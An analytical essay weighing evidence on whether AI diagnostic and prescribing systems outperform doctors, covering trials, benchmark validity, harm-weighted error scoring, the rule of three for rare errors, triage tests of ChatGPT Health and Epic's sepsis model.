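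Those doctors worked under unusual restrictions. They had no colleagues to consult, and the researchers barred them from search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because the cases and their answers are online. All were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. Their experiment shows that the system can draw on far more medical knowledge than one generalist can remember, but it doesn't show that the system would outperform a hospital team.

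None of the patients in the 304 cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in people who have none. This is a serious gap, because clinicians might use the system for thousands of patients with ordinary headaches for every one with a brain tumor.

### What the insulin trial tested

Medical Economics also listed a trial with real patients among the essay's evidence. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start insulin or change their dose. Half received a smart speaker that asked every day about their blood sugar and told them how much insulin to take. Clinicians adjusted the others' doses as usual. The speaker group reached the optimal dose in a median of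 15 days. In the other group, fewer than half had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days.

The speaker followed fixed rules from published guidelines, and each patient's own clinician chose the starting dose, the blood sugar target and the instructions for changing the dose. Nayak and colleagues write that the technology was "not designed to let the AI independently decide" the dose. But it adjusted doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times under usual care, where patients saw a diabetes professional about once in eight weeks. The researchers attribute the improvement to frequent adjustment and patients' adherence to the plan.

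Two other trials support that explanation. In *The Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention (MITI) for Insulin Adjustment*, which helped patients adjust their insulin by mobile phone, 29 of 33 patients reached the optimal dose within 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 27 under usual care. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes the second trial, in which people with type 1 diabetes used either an AI system that adapted their doses or an ordinary dose calculator. Blood sugar control did not differ significantly, though the analysis included only 33 people, and participants followed the AI's advice less often than the calculator's.

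The smart speaker trial is therefore good evidence for automating a routine that clinicians have too little time for, but it provides little evidence about whether AI has better judgment than they do.

### Newer models

The essay sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates notes that newer models have also replaced those in the favorable studies the essay cites. The essay's evidence therefore probably underestimates what current systems can do, and results from 2026 also suggest this.

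The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that takes histories, orders tests and writes treatment plans inside a simulated hospital. It diagnosed more emergency cases correctly than four experienced specialists did. Reviewers who did not know whether a recommendation came from MIRA or a doctor found no dangerous drug interactions in its plans. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study at a Boston emergency department, where the o1-preview model worked from the notes taken on patients' arrival. It named the exact diagnosis or a very close one more often than two senior doctors did.

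The essay's premise is sound for naming a disease from written information, where the best systems do better than many doctors. The essay also acknowledges a few studies in which doctors alone matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

### Does adding a doctor help?

The essay's bolder claim is that a doctor who checks a superior machine makes its results worse. The claim rests largely on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved on the people's results when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Those experiments predate the models that now lead in diagnosis, but a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, according to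 Medical Economics. In one of the studies the essay cites, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for doctors using it.

In terms of the 100 emergencies, these doctors spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. One likely reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a formula's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appeared in about 75% of the studies on the subject and was strongest among experts. Experts can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and accept the machine's output when it is wrong.

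Human-AI teams have had better results in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with AI-supported reading in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

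The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, with AI support, the radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading. They caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual practice. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates, so they did not find more cancers simply by flagging more healthy women. Among the clinical studies in the October 2026 critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, those on breast screening and colonoscopy provide the strongest evidence for AI assistance.

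The Swedish trial cannot refute the essay, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI with one radiologist found slightly more cancers than AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, the first found 4% more and the second 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

| Test | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
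|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases (Nori and colleagues) | 80% correct | 20% | Not tested |
| Simulated hospital, 311 cases (The Decoder) | 87.8% correct | 78.1% for specialists, 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists | – |
| Boston emergency department, 76 cases (Hindustan Times) | 67% correct | 55% and 50% | – |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 (epocrates) | 92% median score | – | 76% |
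| Swedish screening trial (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*) | Not tested | 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 per 1,000 |
| ScreenTrustCAD (same review) | 98 cancers found for every 100 found by two radiologists | 100 | 104 |

The screening results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern. Emanuel and his coauthors exempt radiology from their forecast because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Where AI and radiologists are about equally good and miss different cancers, each can catch some of the other's errors. The Swedish trial also gave the AI and the radiologists separate jobs, which is different from giving a doctor the machine's answer and letting her decide whether to believe it. No general rule about "a human in the loop" covers both arrangements.

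### Wachter's defense of the doctor

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts much of the essay. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors if somebody gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. His doubts are about how the facts reach the machine and what else doctors do.

On the first point, he cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary. Patients often do not know which details matter. In a response that Wachter (2026) published in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the laypeople in the study were relaying somebody else's symptoms. They argued that a participant who read that the patient had the worst headache of her life might tell the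 AI only that it was bad, a mistake a real patient would not have made.

They also cited a study of 461 real urgent-care visits. An AI system questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the recommendation then saw the patient. Experts rated the doctors' treatment choices worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than a test with actors, but it covers only part of a doctor's work. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a critique of what appears to be the same study, notes that the complaints were simple, mostly respiratory or urinary. The AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, and the experts knew which answers came from the AI. The doctors also may not have read the recommendations.

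Wachter's second point is what he calls the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in packages and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Doctors likewise break bad news and help patients settle on the right choice, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, while doctors in the United States make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

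Both sides treat whether to keep doctors and whether to let them overrule the machine as one question. A doctor can tell a patient that she has cancer, and stay with her through treatment, without having the power to overrule the machine's diagnosis. Wachter's examples are good reasons to keep doctors, but most of them are not reasons to give doctors the final say on what disease a patient has. Choosing a treatment is different. If one option offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, the better choice depends on what the patient wants, so no accuracy score can determine it in advance.

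### Better than whom, and at what?

Millar and Kerr's second step requires better results than the average expert, but the patient needs to know how the machine compares with the care she would otherwise get. MIRA outperformed the mixed group of residents and specialists by about 17 percentage points, but the specialists by about 10. A hospital that can send every difficult case to a specialist has less to gain from MIRA than a rural clinic that cannot. The room for improvement also varies by field. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) put doctors' error rates at 1 or 2% in visual specialties such as radiology and dermatology, and at around 15% in many other fields.

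A claim that the machine does better must also specify the outcome. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution about the essay, citing medicine's long experience with measuring quality. He uses a standard scheme, Donabedian's triad, which separates the resources of care, the process of care and what happens to patients. Diagnosing correctly and following a guideline are part of the process. Most of the essay's evidence concerns process, and improvements in process do not always bring equal improvements in health.

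The Swedish screening trial measured both process and outcome. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support, which is a process result. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those that come to light between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is about 12% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers might have been safely left until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, so the 29% overstates what women gained. The AI-supported program is still attractive because it did at least as well with far less work.

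A machine can also do better on average but worse for some patients. If a system beats doctors by ten points overall but trails them on patients with several diseases, the evidence favors the machine for most people and the doctor for that group. Step two already implies this, because it requires a "well-defined" task, and a definition can include the kind of patient. A hospital that relies on the argument therefore has to specify which patients its evidence covers.

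For many patients, the alternative to an automated system is a long wait or no care. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for an AI care company, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Americans are often choosing "between AI and nothing". He describes patients who run out of an essential drug and cannot get a refill, and a diabetic who had not seen his specialist for months. For them, a system somewhat worse than a good doctor could still be much better than waiting. Patients receiving usual care in the smart speaker trial were in a similar position, because they went weeks without anyone adjusting their dose.

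This is a strong reason to allow such systems where care is missing, provided they do less harm than going without, but it is no reason to replace a doctor whom a patient can already see. Whoever pays for care also partly chooses whether it is missing, since a health service that can buy software could also pay nurses to adjust insulin by phone. TecnoAndroid reported that Wachter foresees wealthy patients seeing doctors who use AI, while most others get the machine alone. If the machine alone turns out to be better, as Emanuel expects, the wealthy will be paying for worse decisions. If it is better only than no care, poorer patients will have received a second-rate service, and that comparison would make it look like a success.

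## What does a high accuracy score show about rare, serious errors?

Most comparisons between AI systems and doctors count right answers. Patients also need to know how often a system makes a rare serious error, a mistake that causes grave harm but happens too seldom to appear in an ordinary test. An example is renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed internally. Two systems can both score 99% even if one makes such errors ten times as often.

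### What medical benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with answers that its makers count as right. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions. MedQA, the most common, uses multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exams. Models from 2025 already had little room to improve on questions like these. Four of them correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from the Japanese national exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*.

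Other benchmarks use written cases, such as the journal cases on which Microsoft tested MAI-DxO. Companies also measure how often a system agrees with doctors, as Doctronic did with its treatment plans. Agreement is a poor measure of correctness, because both can make the same mistake, and when they differ the machine may be right. In the study of 461 urgent-care visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited, the AI's recommendations matched the physician's in only 56.8% of cases. Where they differed, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher 64% of the time, according to UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* (2025).

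Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues applied this standard to medical AI in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025). They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks built from exams. They then matched each MedQA question to ten real patient records in which a doctor had written down the same diagnosis or drug, and asked the models to make the decision from the record.

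GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. When it had answered an exam question correctly, it got a matching real case right 29% of the time, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting how it would do with a patient who had the same condition. Llama 3 answered 54% of the exam questions and 48% of the real cases correctly. Its score on real cases rose to 56% when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, so its exam answers were somewhat more informative.

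These models are old, the matching was crude, and GPT-4 often gave no answer when it worked from a record. Today's models would probably do much better on both halves of the experiment. But Alaa and colleagues also found reasons for the gap unrelated to the models' age. MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than doctors' work does. Its cases include only the details needed to answer and come with a list of possible answers, while real records are full of irrelevant details and have no such list.

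### Changing the question

A model that reasons through a medical problem should still get it right after a harmless change to the question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. All six models scored lower on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

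Bedi and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because the model must rule out every option instead of recognizing a good one. The researchers did not test doctors on the altered questions, and doctors' scores might have dropped too.

Rewording a question without changing its answer options is a cleaner test. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested 16 open models on reworded diagnostic questions, after a clinical expert checked that the meaning was the same. Some models' answers were much more stable than others', and models specialized in medicine had no consistent advantage. Several models stayed highly confident even when their answers were unstable.

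*PSF-Med* (2026) reports a similar test with questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 19.3% of rewordings and Claude Haiku 4.5 after 22.8%. Both figures come from the 500 questions on which models were most likely to change their answers, so they overstate how often this happens in general.

The most extreme result comes from *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which software agents altered each question for up to five rounds until the model failed. This overturned 94% of the answers that had been correct. Ordinary patients don't search for wording that will mislead the model, so the 94% doesn't estimate the error rate they would face. But they do describe the same illness in many ways, and a benchmark usually contains only one of them.

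### Scoring harm instead of correctness

A treatment plan can contain ten sensible steps and one dangerous one, or omit the most important one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such errors. They took 100 written requests for specialist advice from primary care doctors at Stanford and changed details to protect the patients' identities. They then listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

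A system makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out a needed one. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response, which the researchers present as the weaker one, recommended going ahead slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

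The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one. All the systems also scored lower when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

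No patient received any of this advice, and the 24.6% is not a forecast of injuries. The automated grader often counted a step as missing if the system had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might have added. The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing in every case, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system they tested.

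### The test of ChatGPT Health

Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and a mistake can be fatal even if the diagnosis is right. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers consumers' health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as laboratory results and one without. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex and in whether they included an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the judgment. In each of the resulting 960 answers, the service had to recommend staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

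News outlets reported the finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 answers, all from two scenarios. In one, a person's asthma attack had lasted 12 hours despite repeated use of an inhaler, and the service underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 answers. In the other, a person with diabetes was developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, and the service underestimated the urgency in five of 32.

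During peer review, the researchers added four classic emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these cases. If the researchers had pooled all six conditions, the headline error rate would have been 17% instead of 52%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers wrote, so neither is the service's error rate for emergencies in general.

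The format of the answer also affects the measured error rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the original 60 cases to six leading models, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, which required one of four letters, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but required a letter.

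Every free answer that counted as a miss told the patient to get care the same day, often with instructions such as going to the emergency department if her blood sugar was above a certain level. The graders had to convert this advice into one of four letters and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked a sample thought that level of urgency was right for some of these patients, and disagreed with the original researchers about the asthma case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how graders scored it.

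According to Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, OpenAI said the original study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That criticism is fair, because the prompt barred the service from asking questions that a real patient could have answered. But it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe in real emergencies, and nobody outside the company has the data to check. Ranji wrote that the decisive test will be triage in real-world situations, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

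### How the more accurate machine can do more harm

Even a valid test can mislead if it counts every error equally. In an invented example, clinicians make a minor error in 2% of cases and a grave one in 0.02%, while a machine makes a minor error in 0.5% and a grave one in 0.05%. If a grave error is 200 times as bad as a minor one, the average harm per case is the minor rate plus 200 times the grave rate.

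| | Accuracy | Harm from minor errors | Harm from grave errors | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 97.98% | 0.02 × 1 = 0.020 | 0.0002 × 200 = 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Machine | 99.45% | 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 | 0.0005 × 200 = 0.100 | 0.105 |

The machine makes about a quarter as many errors but causes 75% more harm. In 100,000 cases, it would prevent 1,500 minor errors but cause 30 additional serious ones.

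The two do equal harm if a severe error is 50 times as bad as a mild one, and below that weight the machine does less. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. With a weight of 24 for severe errors, the machine in the table would do less harm, scoring 0.017 against 0.025. But they chose their weights because the ranking of systems changed little around those values, not because they had worked out how many mild harms equal a severe one.

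The data do not determine the right weight. A weight of 200 is probably far too low if a minor error means an unnecessary blood test and a grave one means a death, but it may be too high if the minor error means a month of untreated pain. A hospital that publishes only an accuracy score in effect weights both errors equally, which hardly anyone would defend.

A hospital could also run an ordinary test and miss the problem. In 1,000 cases, the machine would make about five minor errors and the clinicians about 20, and there is a 61% chance that the machine would make no grave errors. If it made none, the hospital might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the machine was safer.

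### What a clean record proves

Statisticians can quickly work out how high the rate of an error could be when a test has found none. Suppose the system has the same chance *p* of a serious error in every case, and one case does not affect another. The chance of no serious error is 1 − *p* in one case, and so (1 − *p*)ⁿ across *n* cases.

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

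1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3.
4. Therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the **rule of three**. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations. Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not appear in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

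| Cases without a grave error | 95% upper bound on the rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | The original cases in NOHARM |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | The patients whose renewals Doctronic's physicians approve in advance |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 | The patients in both of Doctronic's phases with full review |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | What a target of 1 in 10,000 requires |

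If physicians find no grave errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 12 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 cases with no grave errors, or about 47,000 cases in total if they found one.

The bound must be calculated separately for each group of patients. If only 50 of the 250 take blood thinners and no errors were found among them, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 6%. If no patient in the first phase takes a less common drug, there is no bound for that drug.

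The machine's true rate of grave errors may be far lower than a bound of 1.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use whatever else they know about that rate. For example, a company might argue that grave errors are unlikely from the start because its software checks for dangerous interactions by fixed rules.

This is a sound objection to reading the bound as an estimate, but it helps the company less than it seems to. Suppose that before the trial an analyst expects a rate of around 1 in 10,000 and is 95% sure that it is below 3 in 10,000. After 250 clean cases, the standard calculation lowers that upper limit only to about 2.9 in 10,000. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from what the analyst believed beforehand, so the company has to defend that belief with other evidence.

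A case should also count as error-free only if somebody would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Doctronic's physicians see only what its software collected, and they may never hear what happened to the patient afterward. If a patient has a serious bleed three weeks after a renewal and no one connects the two, the case will still be recorded as error-free.

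### What 99.2% on 500 cases supports

Doctronic reported that its software matched the clinician's treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits, which means the two disagreed in four. Another 500 visits might have produced two disagreements or eight. A standard 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 98.0% to 99.8%, so the software might disagree with clinicians in 2 to 20 of every 1,000 visits.

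That is a respectable result for the question studied. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in which 500 patients came to the clinic. It does not account for the difference between treating a sore throat and renewing a heart drug, or for the chance that the software and the clinician were both wrong. The study also does not show how serious the disagreements would be in the next 500 visits. Even if none of the 500 plans contained a grave error, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors at 0.6%, or about 1 in 167.

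Doctronic's cofounder Adam Oskowitz called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. He said it makes more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit. More checks may well prevent errors, but an "infinitely safer" system would never make any, and no finite number of cases can establish that.

### What a monthly review can find

Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them, as Doctronic's might in its last phase. If the software makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 renewals, it makes about one such error a month.

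Each renewal has a 0.9999 chance of being free of such an error, so the chance that all 1,000 reviewed renewals are free of it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The physicians therefore have a 9.5% chance of being shown even one grave error that month. If they recognize only half of the errors they are shown, their chance of noticing one drops to about 5%. Over a full year the software would make about 12 grave errors, with a 30% chance that none of them was in the sample.

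A monthly review is still useful because it can quickly reveal common problems. If the software started making a mistake in 1% of cases after an update, physicians who read 1,000 cases would almost certainly see it. They are also more likely to find rare errors if they choose cases deliberately. Reading every renewal of a blood thinner and a few renewals of skin creams would find more serious errors than reading a random sample of the same size. The service could also check which patients went to the hospital soon after a renewal, since a physician wouldn't need to spot the error first.

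### One mistake, many patients

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful for software. Doctors differ in training, habits and tiredness, so one doctor's mistake is a poor guide to what the next doctor will do. A single AI model may make the same mistake with every patient who has the same problem, and statisticians call such errors correlated.

In the triage test, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health would show people with suicidal thoughts a crisis message directing them to urgent help. In one scenario, the person had already identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, although the results had nothing to do with the danger. Changing the person's race or sex made no difference.

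Test cases also provide less evidence when their results are correlated. A reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper objected, in the published review file, that 960 prompts do not amount to 960 tests if the variations barely affect the answers. If the service's 128 correct answers on classic emergencies were independent, they would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its error rate for such cases. But they cover only four conditions, so they provide little evidence about any other condition.

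If a test has *n* items in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the test contains about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent items. NOHARM has 1,100 items, made up of 11 versions of each of 100 cases, and Wu and colleagues report correlations between 0.5 and 0.85 within a case. The 1,100 items therefore contain about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals, but a company that advertises thousands of test questions may not make the same adjustment.

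Correlated errors also change who gets hurt. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients takes a dangerous pair of drugs and one doctor in ten misses it, so the doctors' error rate is 1 in 10,000. A machine that always caught that pair but always missed a different one, taken by 1 in 10,000 patients, would have the same error rate. A patient who takes the first pair has a 90% chance that her doctor will catch it, and if her doctor misses it, the next one will probably catch it. Every patient who takes the second pair gets the wrong decision from the machine, and running the machine again at the next renewal does not help.

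A second opinion is worth more when it comes from a different system. Wu and colleagues had language models review each other's advice, and review by another company's model improved the results by 2.6 percentage points more than a model's review of its own work. This small difference suggests that models from different companies still share many mistakes.

The same uniformity makes a machine's errors easier to correct. If a doctor overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs, a medical board can retrain that doctor, but others who overlook it will keep doing so until they are retrained too. Once a company knows that its software misses the pair, it can search its logs for every patient affected and change the software for all future patients on the same day. An early report of a single injury might prevent hundreds of others.

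How much this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the first error. An error in 1 of 10,000 renewals could go unnoticed for months while the software repeats it with every similar patient. A correction may also cause new mistakes elsewhere. The 30,000 clean cases are evidence about the version of the software that decided them, and a company that updates its model every month may never collect 30,000 on any one version. The company can reuse some of the old evidence if it shows that the update didn't change the relevant behavior, for example by running the old cases through the new version.

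### Nobody has tested the doctors this way

Supporters of automation can reply that no doctor has ever had to produce 30,000 cases without a serious error. A doctor who makes 20 such decisions a day, 225 days a year, would need almost seven years to make that many, and nobody would check them all. Hospitals rarely measure how often their clinicians make serious errors in a particular kind of decision. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's figure of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year does not measure how many patients are seriously harmed when a busy clinician renews a prescription. If clinicians make a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, a machine that makes one in every 5,000 would save lives even though it missed a target of 1 in 10,000.

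Wu and colleagues make the same point when they ask "compared with what?" They had 101 generalist physicians write plans for NOHARM cases and scored the plans the same way they scored the AI systems. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. This is better evidence than an AI system's score alone because it shows how clinicians do on the same cases. But each group had about 200 plans, so the comparison is evidence about common errors, not rare ones.

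The reply is a decisive objection to any rule that bans a machine until it is nearly perfect while setting no standard for the clinicians it would replace. It does not show that the machine is safer. If nobody knows either error rate, the machine could make serious errors five times as often as clinicians, or a fifth as often. Misjudging the machine would also affect many more patients, because one system can serve a whole country. If the clinicians' rate is unknown, it is sensible to measure it.

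### What could settle the comparison

A study of methoxyflurane, a painkiller that patients inhale in emergency care, shows how researchers do this for drugs. Regulators wanted to know whether the drug harmed the liver. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the risk below 1 in 417. The researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver trouble for other reasons, so they also followed a similarly sized group who received other treatment to tell whether the drug made any difference.

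Doctronic's two phases of full review also cover 1,250 patients, but the pilot has no such comparison group. Some patients on blood thinners will bleed no matter who renews their prescriptions. If three of Doctronic's patients bleed, the state will not know whether more or fewer would have bled had a clinic renewed their prescriptions.

A fair comparison would randomly assign similar patients to the machine or to ordinary care. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a serious error, perhaps a hospital admission for bleeding within 30 days of a renewal, and look equally hard for it in both groups. Any experts judging whether a decision was wrong would not know whether the machine or a clinician had made it. The company would keep the same version of the software throughout, or report results for each version separately.

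The study would need about 61,000 cases in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the earlier example, where the grave-error rate was 0.02% for clinicians and 0.05% for the machine. A study of this size would be expensive but possible, since the Swedish screening trial enrolled about 106,000 women.

Researchers would need fewer patients if they studied only those most at risk. If grave errors were ten times as common among people on blood thinners, for both clinicians and the machine, about 6,100 cases in each group would be enough. The result would apply only to people on blood thinners. The other drugs on the list would remain untested, though a wrong renewal is less likely to kill someone with those drugs than with blood thinners.

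## Can a system recognise the cases it should not decide?

A system can abstain, which means referring a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. If its serious errors are concentrated among unusual patients, it could decide the ordinary cases and refer the rest. IDx-DR abstains when its photographs are too blurred to read, and Doctronic's software abstains when it escalates a request to a physician. Abstention protects patients only if the system refers the cases it would get wrong, and many of those are unlike the cases it was trained on.

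### When patients, equipment or records change

Unfamiliar cases become more common when the patients, the equipment or the records change. Statisticians call this distribution shift. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the examples of a country's population ageing, a hospital introducing a new blood test, and electronic records replacing paper ones. For X-ray software, a new machine can have the same effect.

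Changes in record-keeping are easy to overlook because the patients may be no different. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) names updates to diagnostic codes as one reason clinical models get worse after hospitals install them. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a subtler problem, in which a change in practice alters what staff record and when. If doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried, a model can learn that the order itself predicts trouble, whatever the result. If the hospital then starts giving everyone the test, the order no longer predicts trouble.

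Models may rely heavily on such clues. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports on models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. Across about 42.9 million hospitalizations, these models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

### Epic's sepsis model

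Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Staff then decide what to do, so the model is decision support.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts in 18% of all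 hospitalizations. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model built this way can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model looked accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when an alert is of little use.

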